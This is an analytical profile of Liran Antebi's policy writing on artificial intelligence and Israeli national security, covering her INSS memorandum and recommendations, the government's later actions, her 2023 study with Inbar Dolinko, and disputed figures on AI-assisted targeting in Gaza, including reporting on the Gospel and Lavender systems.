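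That majority may now take the issue to another forum. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports growing dissatisfaction with the CCW, and many people argue that progress could be faster elsewhere. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty that willing states wrote among themselves, but they would not have to join it, and Antebi does not expect regulation to work without them.

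## What has she advised Israel to do about artificial intelligence?

Antebi thinks Israel should manage AI much as it has managed cyber security, with a national strategy, a body to carry it out and a permanent budget. Israel had none of these for AI when she began writing on the subject. Even so, Antebi and Dolinko (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Policy*, called the country a leader in developing the technology, though they found its research on AI policy relatively limited. Inbar Dolinko was also the research assistant on Antebi's main work in this field, the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*.

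### The expert team and its diagnosis

INSS convened a team of experts in 2019 to recommend a national policy. INSS published Antebi's memorandum in Hebrew in September 2020, five months before the English version. She meant it partly as a guide for commanders and officials with little technical background.

Antebi thanks the team's dozen or so members in the preface to the INSS memorandum. They included the chief data officer of the IDF's telecommunications branch, the head of AI at the administration that develops Israel's weapons, and several specialists from industry. She names the head of a data science group in the Prime Minister's Office only as "Mr. Tal". Antebi took sole responsibility for the text, but the team's discussions helped her draw up the list of problems and the recommendations. She identifies no member as a lawyer or an ethicist, which is a gap, since the recommendations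 cover law and ethics.

Antebi attributes Israel's strengths mostly to the movement of people between the military and companies. Talented conscripts train in technical units such as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence, and then found or join companies. When they return for reserve duty, they bring back what they have learned there. Officials, academics and founders also work close together and often know one another. She reported that the number of Israeli companies working in AI rose from 512 in 2014 to 1,150 in 2018, when they raised about $2.25 billion.

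In her conclusion, Antebi writes that Israel has a relative advantage in AI, but in an earlier chapter she writes that it does not seem to have any special advantages in AI itself, only in areas such as big data and hardware. The earlier claim fits better with the weaknesses she lists.

The army used to develop technology that companies later adopted, but by 2020 companies did most of the development and the army adapted their products. Security bodies could not match private salaries. Their contracts took so long that startups struggled to work with them, and secrecy rules kept specialists from moving between organisations. Senior officers often did not understand AI systems and were reluctant to act on the systems' analyses.

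Antebi also warned about Iran, which ranked ninth in the world for number of AI publications in 2018, while Israel ranked 46th. These rankings are a weak measure of military strength, because they count papers regardless of quality and Iran has about nine times as many people as Israel, but they do show that Iran was investing in the field.

### The safety problems she names

Many AI systems are "black boxes" that cannot explain how they reached a result. Antebi thought this mattered especially in national security, where a problem usually has several possible solutions and officials need to know why a system chose one. Even so, she argued in the INSS memorandum that because people also make serious errors, it is better to rely on a machine when it is statistically less likely to err, unless a country decides on moral or legal grounds not to.

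This rule is sensible if somebody can measure the error rate, but she explains elsewhere in the memorandum why that is difficult. Security agencies collect most of their data in routine times, and war changes the statistics. She compares training on such data to preparing for a war that has already happened. An error rate measured in peacetime may therefore not hold in the first week of a war, when the system's advice would matter most.

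Other dangers come from systems working as designed. An AI system may behave unpredictably when it meets an enemy's system that learned from different data. If both sides automate their decisions, events could move too fast for any commander to understand or control, a situation that Antebi and others call "hyperwar". An army that relies on AI also becomes vulnerable to power cuts, software failures and attacks. She advised Israel to keep weapons, vehicles and communications that work without AI. She admitted that this would cost more and could put Israel at a disadvantage against enemies more willing to depend on the technology.

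Antebi had already written about coding errors in such systems and cyberattacks on them in a 2020 article in INSS's *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security*. Her co-author, Gil Baram, a cyber researcher at Tel Aviv University, was also on the expert team. Antebi and Baram also pointed out that a person may make the final decision on a recommendation the computer has calculated by itself, usually in a way that nobody can explain. Human approval is then a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the person approves a conclusion without seeing the reasons for it.

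### What she recommended

The memorandum's central proposal is a national strategy with a body to manage it and a program lasting several years. The other recommendations, which the INSS summary groups by field, include the following:

- On research, Israel should first add AI to products in which it already leads, such as unmanned aircraft. It should develop software that handles Hebrew well, and the defence establishment should do research of its own instead of relying on universities.
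- On money, the state should set a permanent budget and pay for security research that nobody else would fund.
- On people, the security organisations should agree on common jobs, standards and incentives, so that specialists can move between them and have a reason to stay. They should also teach AI to senior staff without technical training.
- On law and ethics, Israel should set safety standards, write a code of ethics for defence AI and decide which systems must keep human supervision.

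She also advised Israel to prioritize AI that helps people over AI that replaces them until the technology had proved safe and officials had dealt with the legal questions. She considered infrastructure and people the most urgent problems. The recommendations are sound but general. They include no costs or deadlines, and most do not name a responsible ministry, so a government could accept nearly all of them without doing much.

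Antebi proposed that the state provide hardware, cloud computing and connections for the whole security community, with a permanent budget. An AI system needs large amounts of data and computing power to learn. Israel did not have enough servers, and its security agencies could not simply rent commercial ones, because they handle classified information and stay off outside networks. Each agency therefore had to rely on its own machines and databases, and units within an agency sometimes could not use each other's. Storage was expensive, so agencies at times erased sensor data that could have trained future systems. Antebi also proposed a data strategy that would give agencies access to one another's data while protecting it.

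Part of this has happened. *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023) described Project Nimbus, a state cloud project worth roughly 4 billion shekels (about €1 billion), in which the IDF is a key participant. The army has also built its own private cloud. Dolinko and Antebi thought shared cloud services could solve the storage problem and make it easier to exchange data and algorithms.

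But Amazon and Google won the Nimbus contract, so the remedy makes Israel rely on foreign companies. In February 2026 INSS published a paper on digital sovereignty, which warned that Israel increasingly depends on foreign-controlled infrastructure, including that of global cloud providers.

### What the government did

The government also commissioned an AI plan, from a committee set up in 2018 under Isaac Ben-Israel, one of the main architects of Israel's cyber strategy, and Eviatar Matania. Its report, known as the National Initiative, went to the prime minister in September 2020, the same month that Antebi's memorandum appeared in Hebrew. The committee had more than 300 experts and looked at AI in every area of life, while Antebi concentrated on security. Unlike Antebi, it also gave a cost for its plan, 1-2 billion shekels a year for five years.

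The government adopted neither plan as a whole. According to Dolinko and Antebi, the main reason was political instability. Israel held five elections between April 2019 and November 2022 and went three years without a state budget. A second committee, under Orna Berry, proposed a narrower program and advised starting with 550 million shekels for urgent projects, between 5 and 11 percent of what the National Initiative had sought over five years. The program received money once a budget passed in November 2021.

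Israel took longest to act on Antebi's central recommendation. In May 2023 no single body was responsible for defence AI, and in November 2024 the State Comptroller reported that Israel still lacked a long-term national AI strategy. In 2025 the government set up a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, close to what she had asked for about five years earlier. Early that year, the Israel Innovation Authority chose Nebius to build a national supercomputer for AI. The supercomputer is meant for companies and universities, so it helps with the general shortage of computing power more than with the needs of classified work, which was her concern.

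Some narrower ideas progressed faster. Dolinko and Antebi described a national plan for language software in Hebrew and Arabic, backed by the Defence Ministry's research directorate and two civilian bodies. The army and Microsoft created an AI course that any soldier can take on a phone, with a classified part for majors and above. In February 2023 the Defence Ministry announced a new administration for future technologies, including AI.

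By mid-2023 neither the IDF nor the ministry had publicly stated a position on explainability, bias or the ethics of military AI. The only public Israeli document on AI ethics came from the innovation ministry, and the authors read it as a sign that Israel meant to follow other leading countries in this area.

The government later acted on recommendations in Antebi's memorandum, but it is hard to say how much of the progress was due to her. Serving officials sat on her expert team, so their organisations may already have wanted some of what it recommended. The need for Hebrew software and more servers was also obvious to many people in the field.

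### The organised mess

Dolinko and Antebi wrote the 2023 study for the Defense AI Observatory, a research group at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. The study's title refers to how Israel developed military AI without a plan. Units, companies and universities started projects when they saw a need, and the state mostly let the market lead. Dolinko and Antebi attribute this to an informal culture and to constant threats that required quick responses.

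Israel has no public total for its spending on defence AI because the budgets of the army and the Defence Ministry are classified. Even some members of the Knesset cannot see them.

The army trains conscripts quickly because they serve for only 24 to 32 months. Technical training usually takes two to six months, which leaves roughly a year and a half to two and a half years of skilled work from each person. Many then leave for industry, which helps the economy and the reserves but makes it harder for the army to keep experienced people.

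The study covers more than weapons. The army uses or is developing AI to run warehouses, warn soldiers near Gaza of anti-tank missiles and decide which videos from the Syrian border its observers should watch first. One laboratory predicts which soldiers are likely to extend their service. At checkpoints, facial recognition identifies Palestinians with permits to work in Israel. The authors say this shortens queues but acknowledge that it is controversial.

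They thought Israel was strongest in intelligence, and wrote that AI had allowed the country to stay ahead of potential threats and protect its citizens. Hamas attacked a few months later, on October 7. The failure to prevent the attack had many causes besides technology, but it makes their claim look much too confident.

The authors advise Israel to overcome the mess with a national plan, a budget and proper oversight, despite the word "embracing" in the title. They are probably right about computing and training, which are too expensive for each unit to arrange alone. But they credit informality with much of Israel's success and do not explain how a central body would avoid slowing down the people who produced that success. In her own memorandum, Antebi describes how slow the defence bureaucracy can be.

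Speakers at the INSS conference on generative AI in July 2023 shared many of these worries. Manuel Trajtenberg, then the institute's executive director, argued that a small country should aim for quality over quantity by keeping its talented young people. Tamir Hayman said the army could not solve the problem alone and called for a national plan.

According to the INSS summary, Israel had just fallen two places in the Global AI Index. Dolinko and Antebi had listed it fifth that spring, so the drop would put it seventh. Speakers also feared that Israel's political crisis might discourage specialists from working with the defence establishment.

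### Two hundred targets in twelve days

In public appearances in 2025 and 2026, including a Calcalist conference and a Ynet panel, Antebi moved from national policy to what AI does in war. She answered "yes and no" to the question of whether it is a superweapon. Her main example of its power was from Israel's May 2021 fighting with Hamas in Gaza, which Israel calls Operation Guardian of the Walls.

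Antebi had already used this example in her 2023 study with Dolinko. They wrote that the IDF produced 200 high-quality targets in twelve days and that the air force attacked half of them. Producing that many had previously taken almost a year, about thirty times as long. One of the programs involved, the Gospel, recommends targets to the army.

The study gives no source for the figure, but it must have come from the IDF, because nobody else could have counted the targets. The army has not been consistent about the numbers. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff during the operation, said in 2023 that the new system had produced 100 targets a day, compared with 50 a year previously. At that rate, twelve days would have yielded 1,200 targets, not 200. The lower figure may include only the most valuable targets.

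Either way, the number measures how fast the army produces targets. A target here is a place or person that the army has decided it may attack, and the count includes mistakes. It does not show how many targets the army identified correctly or how many civilians died in the strikes. An army can also produce more targets by assigning more analysts or accepting weaker evidence.

The 2023 study said that AI had "reduced collateral damage", but gave no casualty figures to support this. A largely unchanged version, published as a book chapter in 2024, replaced this phrase with a statement that AI had increased accuracy. The new wording is more cautious about civilians, but the chapter gives no error rate.

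The best-known criticism of Israeli targeting came in April 2024 from the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the IDF knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the IDF did not attack everyone on the list. The officers also said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The IDF denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts, who have to examine each target independently.

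Abraham's account relies on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check the army's denial either. But the officers describe the weakness that Antebi and Baram identified in 2020, when they wrote about people making decisions based on recommendations that nobody could explain. A person with 20 seconds can do little more than accept the machine's answer. Antebi does not appear to have replied publicly to this criticism. Her memorandum suggests that a reply would need to include an error rate measured in wartime and a comparison with analysts working without the system.

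In the same recent appearances, she argued for more autonomy on land. The military case is good, since a robot can go where a soldier might die, but autonomy on land is also her employer's business. Her memorandum had advised Israel to prioritize AI that supports people until the technology proved safe. A robot that finds its own way through a tunnel could meet that condition fairly soon, because engineers can test it in tunnels without an enemy. Testing whether a robot can decide whom to shoot there would be much harder.
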